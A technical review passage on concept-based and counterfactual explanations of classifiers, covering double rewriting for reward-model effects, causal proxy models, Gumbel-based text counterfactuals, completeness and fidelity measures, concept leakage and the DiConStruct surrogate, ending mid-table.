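Recent medical work also checks concepts other than the target. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses predictors to confirm that attributes such as sex and age stay the same when another attribute changes. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) also measures the concepts that the intervention should have affected. But it acknowledges that these measurements can't be judged precisely on real medical images because, unlike with artificial digits, the true causal effects are unknown.

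A generator could pass all of these tests and still mislead. For example, it might change people's ages convincingly but also switch the backdrop between light and dark each time. An empty edit would still change nothing, changing the age back would restore the backdrop, the age predictor would output the requested age, and predictors for sex or glasses would show no change. But if the classifier associates dark backdrops with old people, the explanation will attribute the effect of the backdrop to age.

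*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) notes that composition, effectiveness and reversibility hold in every causal model. Passing tests of all three perfectly would therefore show that the images are counterfactuals in some causal model, but that model may not describe how the photographs came about. For the same reason, a tester who doesn't know how the world produces images can check composition but not whether an edited face still belongs to the same person.

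### Rewriting a text twice

A language model is the obvious choice for generating changed text. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) consider true counterfactual texts intractable to produce and use rewrites as approximations.

Rewrites tend to change more than the instructions ask for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute it had to change. When the text was a question, it often answered the question. They were studying reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences during training. They wanted to measure how much a reward would change if one attribute of a response, such as its sentiment or length, changed and everything else stayed the same. They need no causal graph over the attributes, because changing one is not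 supposed to affect the others.

Write R(y) for the reward of text y, and Re(y, a) for a rewrite that gives the attribute the value a, where 1 means present and 0 absent. If y(a) is the perfect counterfactual text, the error of a single rewrite is

R(Re(y, a)) − R(y(a))

Nobody can measure this error directly, because that would require y(a), which the rewrite was meant to approximate.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text again, back to its original attribute value, and compare the two rewrites with each other. The original's reward drops out of the calculation. For each text they compute

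δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

and the average of δ over all texts estimates the average effect. Averaging over only the texts that have the attribute, or only those that lack it, gives the effect for that group, and the two can differ a lot.

To see why this helps, suppose that the reward is a sum g(a, t) + k(s). Here t covers things that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and s covers things that it may change, such as spelling. Take a text that has the attribute. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives

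g(1, t) − g(0, t) + k(original spelling) − k(spelling after one rewrite)

The first two terms are the true effect, and the rest is bias. Comparing the two rewrites gives

g(1, t) − g(0, t) + k(spelling after two rewrites) − k(spelling after one rewrite)

If spelling after one rewrite and after two follows the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average.

This assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that the reward is a sum in which these changes do not interact with anything else. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded rewards and independently sampled texts, the estimate is unbiased and converges to the true effect as the sample grows. They stress that the conditions are sufficient and that the theorem shows only that the method can work.

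Their main experiment measured how a reward model's reward for a film review depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, with typos in 30% of the words, the original had a reward of −7.6 and both rewrites had −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is therefore −2 points, while the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as they added more typos, and so did a naive comparison of reviews that started with vowels and consonants. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

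Correcting typos in both directions is exactly the kind of error that the method can remove, so this test favours it. A less tidy test used a sentiment classifier, whose output should not depend on a review's length. Using about 9,000 reviews, the researchers raised the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100% and lowered it correspondingly among the negative ones. The naive estimate was badly distorted. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation between length and sentiment grew. In a further test on 5,148 responses, they estimated the effect of helpfulness while varying its correlation with complexity. The double-rewrite estimate was again steadier, but the true effect was unknown, so a steady estimate could still have been wrong.

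On several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did, which suggests that their well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of the comparison. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60.

One sample text shows both the appeal and the limits of double rewriting. The original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o instead explained what the service Task Rabbit does, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When the explanation was rewritten to be negative again, it scored 0.094. The single rewrite gives a sentiment effect of 0.031, while the double rewrite gives only 0.014 because it compares two explanations. But neither shows how a more positive request for clarification would have scored. The errors cancel only on average, so double rewriting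 is a poor basis for explaining a single case.

It also fails when the errors are all in the same direction. If each rewrite makes a text more polished than the last, the second will differ from the first in polish as well as in the attribute. By the same reasoning, comparing a face edited by StarGAN with the output of an empty edit, instead of with the original photograph, should remove much of the unwanted age adjustment, because the adjustment affects both images. It would not remove the smudges around grey hair, which appear only when StarGAN adds grey hair.

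### Real matches and proxy models

The changed input can be a real example, which avoids the artefacts of generation. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) used the restaurant reviews of Abraham and colleagues, which are labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. To approximate a review with worse food, they looked for another review with a negative food label and the same other three labels. A different person wrote the matched review about a different meal, so its length, tone and anything else the labels don't cover can also differ. Matching needs only labels, not paid workers to edit reviews, and it produced 74,574 pairs, compared with 19,684 from human editing.

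They used the pairs to train a causal proxy model, which predicts the black box's response to a changed text without needing that text. The proxy starts as a copy of the black box and is trained to match its output on ordinary reviews. When a review has an added marker that means "the food is now negative", the proxy is trained to match the black box's output for the other review in the pair. To explain a new prediction, one adds the marker to the review and subtracts the black box's output for the original review from the proxy's output.

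Another version reserves a section of the proxy's internal activations for each concept. To change the food concept to negative, it replaces the food section with the one the proxy computes for another review that is negative about the food. Training the proxy to give the right output after this swap forces it to keep its information about food in that section.

Wu and colleagues measured error as the distance between the predicted change in the black box's outputs and the actual change when the input was a human-edited review. For a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, the best previous method had an error of 0.74. The proxy with markers had an error of 0.63 after training on matched pairs and 0.45 after training on human edits. Adding the same human edits to the training data of an earlier method reduced its error only to 0.73, so extra data alone can't explain the improvement.

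Having GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite each review sometimes worked just as well. For a classifier built on a simpler type of network, GPT-3's error was 0.49 with human edits as examples in the prompt, compared with 0.54 for the proxy with reserved sections. With matched reviews as the examples, GPT-3's error was higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.64 for the proxy.

These results probably overstate how well the proxies trained on human edits perform. The same pool of crowdworkers wrote the edits for training and testing, so if they tended to make complaints shorter or angrier as well as more negative, a proxy would score higher for learning that habit. A proxy also produces no changed text to inspect.

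The proxies classified reviews about as well as the original models, so Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the black box. The proxy's explanations of its own predictions were more accurate than its explanations of the original model's. For a classifier built on GPT-2, the error of the version with reserved sections fell from 0.41 to 0.36. This only helps people who can replace the model, and an outside auditor usually can't.

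### Holding the randomness fixed

If a language model wrote the original text, we should hold its random draws fixed along with the other factors. The model generates each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so if we change its instructions and run it again, some of the differences will come from new random draws rather than from the new instructions.

Two research groups, led by Ravfogel and Chatzi, wrote the random choice of token as a structural function. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The model gives each possible token v a score λ(v). The method adds a separate random number U(v) to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is as likely to be picked as it is under ordinary sampling. The numbers U(v) are the exogenous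 variables.

Suppose "good" has a score of 1.0 and "bad" a score of 0, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are 1.2 and 0.5, so the model writes "good". If new instructions change the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, the same random numbers give 0.6 and 1.1, and the model writes "bad". In practice we see only the chosen token and the scores. Many values of the random numbers U are consistent with these, so abduction gives a distribution over U, and the counterfactual text is uncertain. The method also needs access to the model's scores, which a black-box model may not provide.

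Pona and colleagues object that this holds the wrong thing fixed. Seeing a token is evidence that its random number was high, so the method raises the probability of the same token in the new situation, even if it means something different there. In their example, a language model playing an adventure game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion. In the lion scene, option 2 is to face the animal, so the method makes a cautious player more likely to be reckless. If the new scene has more options than the old one, the extra options have no random numbers.

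Their alternative, which they call abstract counterfactuals, works with the meaning of an action. They add a variable Y to the causal model, in this case whether the action is cautious or courageous. Abduction uses the observed value of Y and ignores the token. The method then works out how likely each value of Y is in the new situation, and reweights the available actions to match:

P(action | Y, new situation) ∝ P(Y | action, new situation) × P(action | new situation)

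If Y is cautious, facing the lion has zero probability, and the two cautious options split the probability in proportion to their original probabilities under the model. This requires only samples from the model, but someone has to choose Y, either by training a classifier on labelled examples or by having another language model suggest categories.

They tested the method on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, after altering the model's internal activations so that it would write about women instead of men. With profession as Y, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% when they held the token-level randomness fixed. In a test on Reddit comments, where they changed the last token of the prompt, the main emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32%.

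These figures show that the method works as intended, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. Pona and colleagues treat a change of profession as an unwanted side effect. Yet GPT-2 XL may well associate some professions with men and others with women. If so, a different profession is part of what the model would have written about a woman. Anyone looking for gender bias would want to see those changes, but choosing profession as Y removes most of them.

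## Are the chosen concepts enough?

Choosing profession as Y determines in advance which of GPT-2 XL's behaviors can appear in an explanation. Any concept vocabulary limits explanations in this way. If a vocabulary for faces has no term for image quality, no explanation will include image quality, however heavily the classifier relies on it. How much this matters depends on what the vocabulary is for. A strong standard requires the concepts to account for everything the black-box model does, while a weaker one requires only that they include whatever would change its predictions.

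### The strong standard: completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for the strong standard. It measures how much of a network's accuracy survives when the network can use only the concepts:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the network's accuracy on labelled test data, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A_concepts is the best accuracy obtainable from the concepts alone:

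A_concepts = max over g of P(y = h(g(v(x))))

Here v(x) lists how strongly each concept appears in the network's internal activations for input x. A small trained network, g, rebuilds the activations from that list. The original network's remaining layers, h, then predict the label, whose true value is y. If a network is 90% accurate on a two-way task, and 80% accurate when it uses only the concepts, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

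Leaving out one concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each concept is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and the model's output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Someone who knows all the concepts but one can only guess the output. TCAV might find none of these concepts important, because it treats each concept's effect as roughly linear.

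Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the same standard in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A vocabulary C is complete if I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the label Y beyond what the concepts provide. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that few real vocabularies meet this standard, because labelling is expensive and people rarely know beforehand which concepts a task will need.

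Yeh and colleagues' completeness score compares accuracies, so it can be perfect even when the concepts describe the network badly. If a network and its concept-based copy are each right 80% of the time on a two-class task, they could disagree on up to 40% of inputs and the score would still be 1. An explanation of one of the network's mistakes might then describe a mistake the copy does not make.

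The score also measures prediction, not causation. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that for one yes-or-no concept c and a model h with outputs +1 and −1, its main term equals

½ + ½ Σ |E[h(x) | c]| P(c)

where the sum runs over the concept's two values. This is the accuracy with which someone could guess the model's output from the concept. In the earlier example of a classifier that responds only to wrinkles, suppose that it labels 90% of grey-haired people old and 90% of everyone else young. Both averages have size 0.8, so the term for grey hair is 0.9, although hair has no effect on the label.

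### The weaker standard: crossing the boundary

Bjøru and colleagues require only that the vocabulary include the concepts whose change would move an input across the decision boundary in the cases of interest. They can require less because they run the black-box model itself on a generated image. That image still contains the residual factors, so anything in the background that the classifier uses still affects the label. A method that replaces the black box with a function of the concepts loses that information, so it needs the strong standard.

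Under the weaker standard, a missing concept usually leaves a gap in the list of explanations without making the others wrong. For example, a classifier might label every photograph with a certain watermark "old", and the score for grey hair could still be correct. But if the generator changes a missing concept along with a listed one, as StarGAN might add a tie along with grey hair, the listed concept's score can be wrong.

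A small vocabulary can be enough for questions about broad concepts. Bjøru and colleagues compare a vocabulary that contains only age, one that adds grey hair and glasses, and one that names every visible sign of age. The total effect of age on the prediction is the same in all three. The direct effect, which leaves out anything that passes through other named concepts, shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is zero in the last one. The vocabulary therefore doesn't need to name every wrinkle to answer what would happen if the woman were old, as long as the generator adds the wrinkles.

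### DiConStruct: a surrogate made of concepts

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, adopt the strong standard. Their explainer is an SCM over the concepts that serves as a surrogate, a separate model trained to approximate the black box's score. It is fast because it generates no changed inputs, and it doesn't affect the black box's accuracy. The user has to supply a causal graph, either from experts or from an algorithm that learns graphs from data.

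A neural network first reads the input and produces an exogenous value u_k for each concept k. A penalty in training can push these values towards independence. The surrogate then works through the graph from causes to effects and gives each concept a probability:

c_k = σ(b_k + σ⁻¹(u_k) + Σ m_jk)

The sum covers the direct causes j of concept k, and b_k is a constant. The function σ⁻¹ turns a probability into log-odds, and σ does the reverse. The black box's score has an equation of the same form, but without a u. The surrogate is trained both to predict the concepts and to match the score.

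The contribution m_jk of each cause has two versions:

global: m_jk = w_jk × σ⁻¹(c_j)

local: m_jk = W_jk(u, s) × σ⁻¹(c_j)

In the global variant, each arrow in the graph has a single weight w_jk for all inputs. In the local variant, a neural network W sets the weight separately for each input, using the exogenous values and the black box's actual score s.

Suppose that "suspicious device" is the only direct cause of a fraud score, with a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0. A probability of 0.9 for the concept has log-odds of 2.2. Multiplying by the weight gives 1.1, which corresponds to a score of 0.75. To find the score without a suspicious device, the explainer lowers the concept's probability, say to 0.1, and the score falls to 0.25, so the effect is −0.5. Moreira and colleagues call this quantity the total effect, but they describe holding the other concepts' predicted values fixed, which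 would leave only the direct effect.

Moreira and colleagues train their surrogate to imitate the black box rather than predict the true label, so the black box's output replaces the true label in the completeness score. A_model then becomes the black box's agreement with itself, which is always 1. The only thing left to measure is how well the concepts predict the black box's output, which is fidelity. The change also lowers the score of a surrogate that is as accurate as the black box but makes different mistakes. They report fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the black box's score.

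DiConStruct was tested on a public collection of 11,788 bird photographs, where the black box had to recognise warblers, and on about 5.5 million transactions from an online retailer, 2% of them fraudulent. For the retailer, the explainers were trained and tested only on the transactions the fraud system was least sure about, 460,000 for training and 107,000 for testing. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions for six concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". Models trained on 1,934 of these then labelled the explainers' training transactions.

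The table gives fidelity on test data. The unconstrained surrogate is an ordinary neural network that imitates the score without using concepts. The ranges in the last row cover different causal graphs.

| Black-box model | Global | Local | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, neural network | 94.3% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Transactions, neural network | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Transactions, decision trees | 92.0–92.5% | 99.4–99.5% | 90.8% |

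### Why does the local variant beat the unconstrained one?

A surrogate limited to seven bird concepts would probably not imitate the black box better than one that can use the whole image. Moreira and colleagues explain that the local variant receives the black box's score as an input.

In the fraud example, suppose the black box gives a transaction a score of 0.25, while the probability of a suspicious device is again 0.9. The network W has access to the score, so it can set the weight to −0.5, which makes the surrogate output exactly 0.25. W could match the score with any concept, relevant or not, unless the concept's probability is exactly one half. Fidelity of 98.8% is therefore no evidence that the concepts are sufficient. The explanation may also be wrong, since a weight of −0.5 implies that a suspicious device makes fraud less likely.

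The global variant doesn't receive the score, so its 94.3% is better evidence. But only about 12.6% of the birds are warblers, so if the black box's scores average about the same, a surrogate that always outputs zero would have a fidelity of about 87%. The global variant's 94.3% is only a little over halfway from there to 100%. Yeh and colleagues subtract the accuracy of guessing in their score for this reason, but the fidelity figures in the table have no such correction.

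### Concept leakage

The global variant may also use information from outside the concept vocabulary, because it represents concepts as probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Concepts with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75 both count as present, but the next step of the calculation can treat them differently.

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value contains information that the concept does not. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses terms from information theory, in which a representation of a concept is sufficient if it keeps everything about the concept and minimal if it keeps nothing else. A leaky representation is not minimal. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men and whose value for "young" also encodes the name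 of a basketball team.

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts from the input and then predict the label from the concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage about the label as

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the predicted value of the concept, c_i its true value, y the label and H(y) the label's entropy, or total uncertainty. A positive result means that the predicted value reveals more about the label than the true value does. A similar score measures what each predicted concept reveals about the others.

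Accuracy alone may not reveal that a model relies on information other than its concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a set of artificial images, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy. The other had learned to use such outside information, and its accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below that of a label predictor trained on true values.

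Missing concepts encourage leakage, because the model still has to predict the label correctly. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. They also point out that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, classify birds about as well after losing 90% of their concepts as before, so the vectors evidently carry much more information than the concepts they are named after.

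Leakage is difficult to measure. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their estimates depended on which classifier they used to make them. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the true amount of leakage.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated images of two types of fictional robot using a known rule about body parts. They trained concept bottleneck models on different vocabularies, then set every concept to its true value. The table shows how accurately a standard model classified the robots.

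| Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| What annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by an image-text model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

With the automated vocabularies, correcting the concepts lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' concept probabilities to yes or no, without correcting any wrong answers. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have been using information in the exact probabilities.

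The same check would be useful for DiConStruct. It predicted the bird concepts with only about 75% accuracy, whereas always guessing each concept's more common value would be right about 66% of the time. These rough concepts still reproduce the score fairly well, which is a reason to suspect leakage, but not proof of it. Moreira and colleagues expect the causal model to reduce leakage somewhat but did not measure it. They suggest trying a version with yes-or-no concepts.

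### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the vocabulary is incomplete. With only 22 concepts for classifying birds, a model with no leakage was 47.6% accurate, while a model that also used 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%. The second model still responded properly to corrections, because its training had rewarded it for predicting the right label after all its concepts had been set to their true values. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

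Espinosa Zarlenga calls this leakage benign because the unnamed values hold the information that the concepts lack, and information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. On this view, a partial explanation is better if the model it explains is accurate.

This is a good argument for leakage in a model that has to make predictions, but a much weaker one for a surrogate meant to explain another model, because leakage increases the surrogate's fidelity while hiding how much the concepts fail to explain. The unnamed values could still be useful if the surrogate kept them separate from the named concepts. The drop in fidelity from removing them would show roughly how much of the black box's behaviour the vocabulary doesn't cover. Moreira and colleagues suggest adding unnamed concepts to DiConStruct for a related reason, to make up for an incomplete vocabulary.

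### What can a fidelity test reveal?

Low fidelity can reveal missing concepts, but it can also have other causes. DiConStruct's global variant, for example, adds up weighted log-odds, so its fidelity may be low because the black box combines the concepts in a more complicated way. Parisini and colleagues recommend that designers of bottleneck models train several label predictors on the true concept values, from a linear one to more flexible ones. If even the flexible ones fail, concepts are probably missing. The same check would work for an explainer if the predictors were trained on the black box's output instead of the label. Using true yes-or-no concept values also prevents leakage.

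The check should cover subgroups, because the concepts can fail in some of them without this being visible in the average. In the robot experiment, 40% of the test robots had kinds of feet that were absent from the training sample, and the annotators' vocabulary had no terms for them. After every listed concept was corrected, the model classified 85.7% of all test robots correctly, but the rate was 77% for robots with these feet and 92% for the rest.

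High fidelity is harder to interpret, even without leakage. Suppose grey hair and wrinkles nearly always occur together. A surrogate that uses only grey hair and one that uses only wrinkles will imitate an age classifier about equally well, but give different predictions for what happens when someone dyes their hair. Fidelity measures how well the surrogate matches the black box on real inputs, but a counterfactual question is about a changed input. Testing the answer requires running the black box on that changed input, which again requires a generator.

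Moreira and colleagues found a similar disagreement in practice between two explainers for the same fraud model, both with fidelity above 90%. One gave each concept nearly the same effect in every transaction, while the other gave effects spread between −1 and 1. Fidelity also gave little information about the causal graph. On the bird data, the global variant scored 93.8% with a graph that had no arrows between concepts and 94.3% with the best graph.

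None of this directly tests the weaker standard. A vocabulary could contain every concept that someone cares about changing and still predict the black box poorly. It could also reach 99% fidelity but lack the one concept that flips the label for a small group of people.

### Choosing concepts before seeing the answer

People tend to list the concepts they expect to matter. An explanation can then test those expectations, but it cannot reveal that the model relies on a concept nobody thought of. Yeh and colleagues warn that the examples people choose to represent a concept may also introduce confirmation bias. Bjøru and colleagues say that ideas about which concepts should guide the model must not influence the vocabulary, since this could hide the unwanted behaviour that an explanation ought to expose.

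Their own selection only partly follows this advice. They chose concepts that correlate with the attribute the classifier was supposed to predict. This is a reasonable way to find what a good age classifier would use, but a faulty one may use something else. If photographs of young and old people in CelebA were blurry equally often, the label for blurry images would not be selected, even if the classifier had learned elsewhere to treat blurred faces as old. Anything that none of the 40 labels describes, such as a watermark, could not be selected either.

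Moreira and colleagues chose their bird concepts by correlation with the black box's score, so the choice at least depends on what the black box does. They kept seven of 28 attributes. But they had first reduced each attribute to its most common value and everything else, so "primary colour" became "black or not", and a yellow bird counted the same as a brown one. If the black box relies on yellow, the concepts cannot represent that. Choosing by correlation can also select a concept that merely accompanies the real cause, and it misses concepts that matter only in combination.

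### Finding concepts that nobody listed

Yeh and colleagues find concepts automatically by searching for directions in a network's activations that together give high completeness. The search favours directions whose closest matches are similar image patches or pieces of text. They suggest that if completeness is high but people can't make sense of the resulting concepts, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. When people supply the concepts instead, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* recommends labelling more of them if the completeness score is low.

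Bjøru and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a network's activations with a few features at a time from a large set. Many of these features correspond to things people can name, and the method needs no labelled concepts, so it could help to find a reliance on lighting or watermarks. But they have not tried it, and someone who can only query the black box has no activations to analyse. After finding a feature, a researcher would still have to name it, add it to the causal graph and train the generator to change it.

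Language models can generate concepts from a description of the task, and an image-text model can estimate which concepts each image contains. This avoids most of the labelling work, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their vocabularies are probably incomplete. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and models that cover the subject well, which rules out some specialised tasks. Parisini and colleagues add that the image-text model's scores may leak information, as they did in the robot experiment.

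A language model given only the task description is also likely to suggest the concepts people would expect. It might do better if it were also shown the inputs on which a concept-based surrogate and the black box disagree most. In the robot experiment, these would have included many robots with unfamiliar feet.

A more direct approach would be to hold all the listed concepts fixed and vary the residual factors until the label changes. If people can name what changed, they have found a missing concept. The search methods for contrastive examples could be adapted for this, with separate predictors to check that the listed concepts stay the same. Many of the changes might be too small for people to see, as in searches over raw pixels. A search that finds nothing also would not prove that the listed concepts are enough.

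## What must be true of the factors left out?

Such a search makes sense only if the residual factors can vary while the concepts stay the same. Bjøru and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the residual factors w are statistically independent of the concepts z. Knowing a person's age, hair and glasses would then not help you guess the backdrop or anything else outside the vocabulary. They also assume that the exogenous variables are independent of one another, so whatever makes someone go grey early would be unrelated to what makes them need glasses.

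The two assumptions are easy to confuse because both concern things the vocabulary leaves out, but either can hold while the other fails. The classifier can respond directly to a backdrop, which is visible in the photograph, whereas a gene for greying affects the photograph only through the hair.

### Where each assumption enters the calculation

Bjøru and colleagues write the joint distribution of all the variables as

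p(u, w, z, x, ŷ) = p(u) p(w) p(z | u) × 1[α(z, w) = x] × 1[h(x) = ŷ]

where the last two factors are 1 if the generator and the classifier give the stated results and 0 otherwise. Because p(w) is a separate factor that does not involve z, changing the concepts leaves it alone:

p(w | do(z)) = p(w)

This equation justifies keeping w at its observed value when explaining a single photograph. If making the person old would have changed part of w, but w is kept fixed, the generated image will differ from how the photograph would have looked.

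Independence requires more than this equation. If a photographer dims the lights for older clients, age affects the lighting and the equation fails. Now suppose one agency happens to have both older clients and a dim studio. Making a client older would not dim the studio, so the equation holds even though age and lighting are correlated. An explanation should then keep the lighting fixed when it changes the client's age. But a generator trained on the photographs can't distinguish these two cases, and may learn to dim the light whenever it makes a face older.

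Because the exogenous variables are independent, a researcher doing abduction can infer each one from just its own concept and that concept's direct causes. In the grey-hair example, the five rules had the same probabilities whether or not a person wore glasses. If something hidden affected both hair and eyesight, a young person's glasses would be evidence about which rule applied, and the rules would need different probabilities for people with and without glasses.

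### Leaving wrinkles among the residual factors

The age classifier's vocabulary has no concept for wrinkles, so they belong to w, although they depend on age. To see what can go wrong, suppose a classifier labels a face old if it has at least two of wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. A young person has none of the three. If this person were old, they would have wrinkles with probability 0.9, grey hair with probability 0.2 and glasses with probability 0.1, all independently.

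| What the generator does to the skin under do(old) | Probability of the label "old" |
|---|---|
| Leaves it smooth | 0.020 |
| Adds wrinkles with probability 0.9 | 0.254 |
| Always adds wrinkles | 0.280 |

The correct answer is 0.254. Leaving the skin smooth misses nearly all of the effect because age affects the image partly through wrinkles, which makes them a mediator. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) warns against controlling for every omitted variable. Researchers should control for confounders, which are common causes, but holding a mediator fixed removes part of the total effect.

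Always adding wrinkles gives nearly the right answer for age, although the explanation doesn't include them. It can cause much larger errors for other concepts. If the generator has learned to produce grey hair and wrinkles together, it may add both when the intervention is only on grey hair. Grey hair alone would never change this person's label, but grey hair with wrinkles always would, so the estimated probability of sufficiency would be 1 instead of 0.

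We could redefine w to contain a person's tendency to wrinkle instead of the wrinkles themselves. That tendency may well be independent of age, but it isn't visible in a smooth young face, so the photograph would no longer determine w. The formula for a single image would then have to average over the possible values of w, as it already does for hair and glasses.

Bjøru and colleagues put every CelebA label they did not select into w. One of these is bags under the eyes, which they describe as a sign of age. They also acknowledge that using the whole photograph as w, as they do with StarGAN, violates independence.

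### When two concepts share a hidden cause

Suppose that half the photographs in a collection come from a studio. In the studio, 90% of people wear makeup and 50% appear to have a pointy nose because of the lighting. In the other photographs, both figures are 10%. Makeup has no effect on how noses look.

In the whole collection, 46% of people with makeup appear to have a pointy nose, compared with 14% of people without it. In a causal model with an arrow from makeup to nose and no hidden common cause, makeup accounts for the entire difference. For someone with neither makeup nor a pointy nose, the model gives a probability of at least (0.46 − 0.14) / 0.86 ≈ 0.37 that makeup would have made their nose look pointy, although the true probability is zero.

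The attractiveness model of Bjøru and colleagues has arrows from makeup to pointy noses and arched eyebrows. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled "not attractive", adding makeup changed the label with probability 0.410, or 0.353 when makeup could not affect any other concept. They conclude that the lower figure underestimates the effect. This is plausible, since people use makeup to change how their nose and eyebrows look. But if the type of photograph explains the correlation between makeup and these features, 0.353 is the better estimate.

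They also calculated that the answer ranges from 0.401 to 0.442 across all the causal models that fit their graph and data. This range excludes 0.353 because none of those models includes a hidden common cause.

Age in years is almost certainly a common cause of grey hair and glasses that the age model leaves out. CelebA labels people only as young or old, but an 80-year-old is more likely than a 55-year-old to have both. For the woman whom the classifier would have labelled old with probability 0.121, the model treats grey hair (probability 0.074) and glasses (about 0.05) as independent. If they tend to occur together, she is less likely to have at least one of them. The 0.121 could fall as low as 0.074 if she would have glasses only when she also had grey hair.

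### One dataset for the classifier, the generator and the graph

Training all the models on the same photographs makes these failures harder to notice. In the earlier example, StarGAN adds a tie along with grey hair, and the classifier responds to the tie. The explanation should expose this reliance on ties, but it attributes the effect to grey hair. People are unlikely to question this, because grey hair is a sensible reason to call someone old.

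Adding ties to the vocabulary helps because StarGAN is then trained to keep grey hair and ties separate. But a program that learns the graph from the same photographs will detect a relationship between them. If someone draws an arrow from grey hair to ties, do(grey hair) will put ties on people, and the score for grey hair will again include the effect of ties. The separate score for ties would at least show that the classifier relies on them.

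Bjøru and colleagues argue that an expert can spot and remove a false connection between named concepts, as they did for age and gender. This is an advantage of an explicit graph, but it does not address associations the generator has learned between a named concept and an unnamed factor.

*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) notes that counterfactual images become harder to produce as confounding in the training data increases. It proposes a generator designed for such data, as does *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023). In both papers, the images are meant for training classifiers to ignore accidental correlations, so the generator must avoid learning those correlations itself.

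Counterfactual images can also reveal the problem. Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used them to expose visual artefacts that medical classifiers relied on, and proposed a score to measure that reliance. Similarly, readers can see an added tie in the edited photographs, but they can't detect it from the probability of sufficiency alone.

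### DiConStruct's independence penalty

Moreira and colleagues consider counterfactual analysis infeasible unless the exogenous variables are independent, so they try to enforce independence when training DiConStruct, their surrogate model. They shuffle each concept's exogenous values separately across a batch of inputs, which removes any connection between the values. One bird's value for wing colour might end up next to another bird's value for bill shape.

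A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell an input's original set of values from a shuffled one. If D(u) is the probability it gives that a set u is original, the penalty is

average of log [D(u) / (1 − D(u))] over the original sets

When the values are independent, the original and shuffled sets look alike, so D(u) is about 0.5 and the penalty is about zero. If D(u) is 0.9 for every original set, the penalty is log 9, or about 2.2. DiConStruct learns to reduce this penalty while predicting the concepts and imitating the black box.

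The table shows fidelity on the bird photographs with and without the penalty. Unlike the global variant, the local variant receives the black box's score as an input.

| Source of the causal graph | Local, no penalty | Local, penalty | Global, no penalty | Global, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
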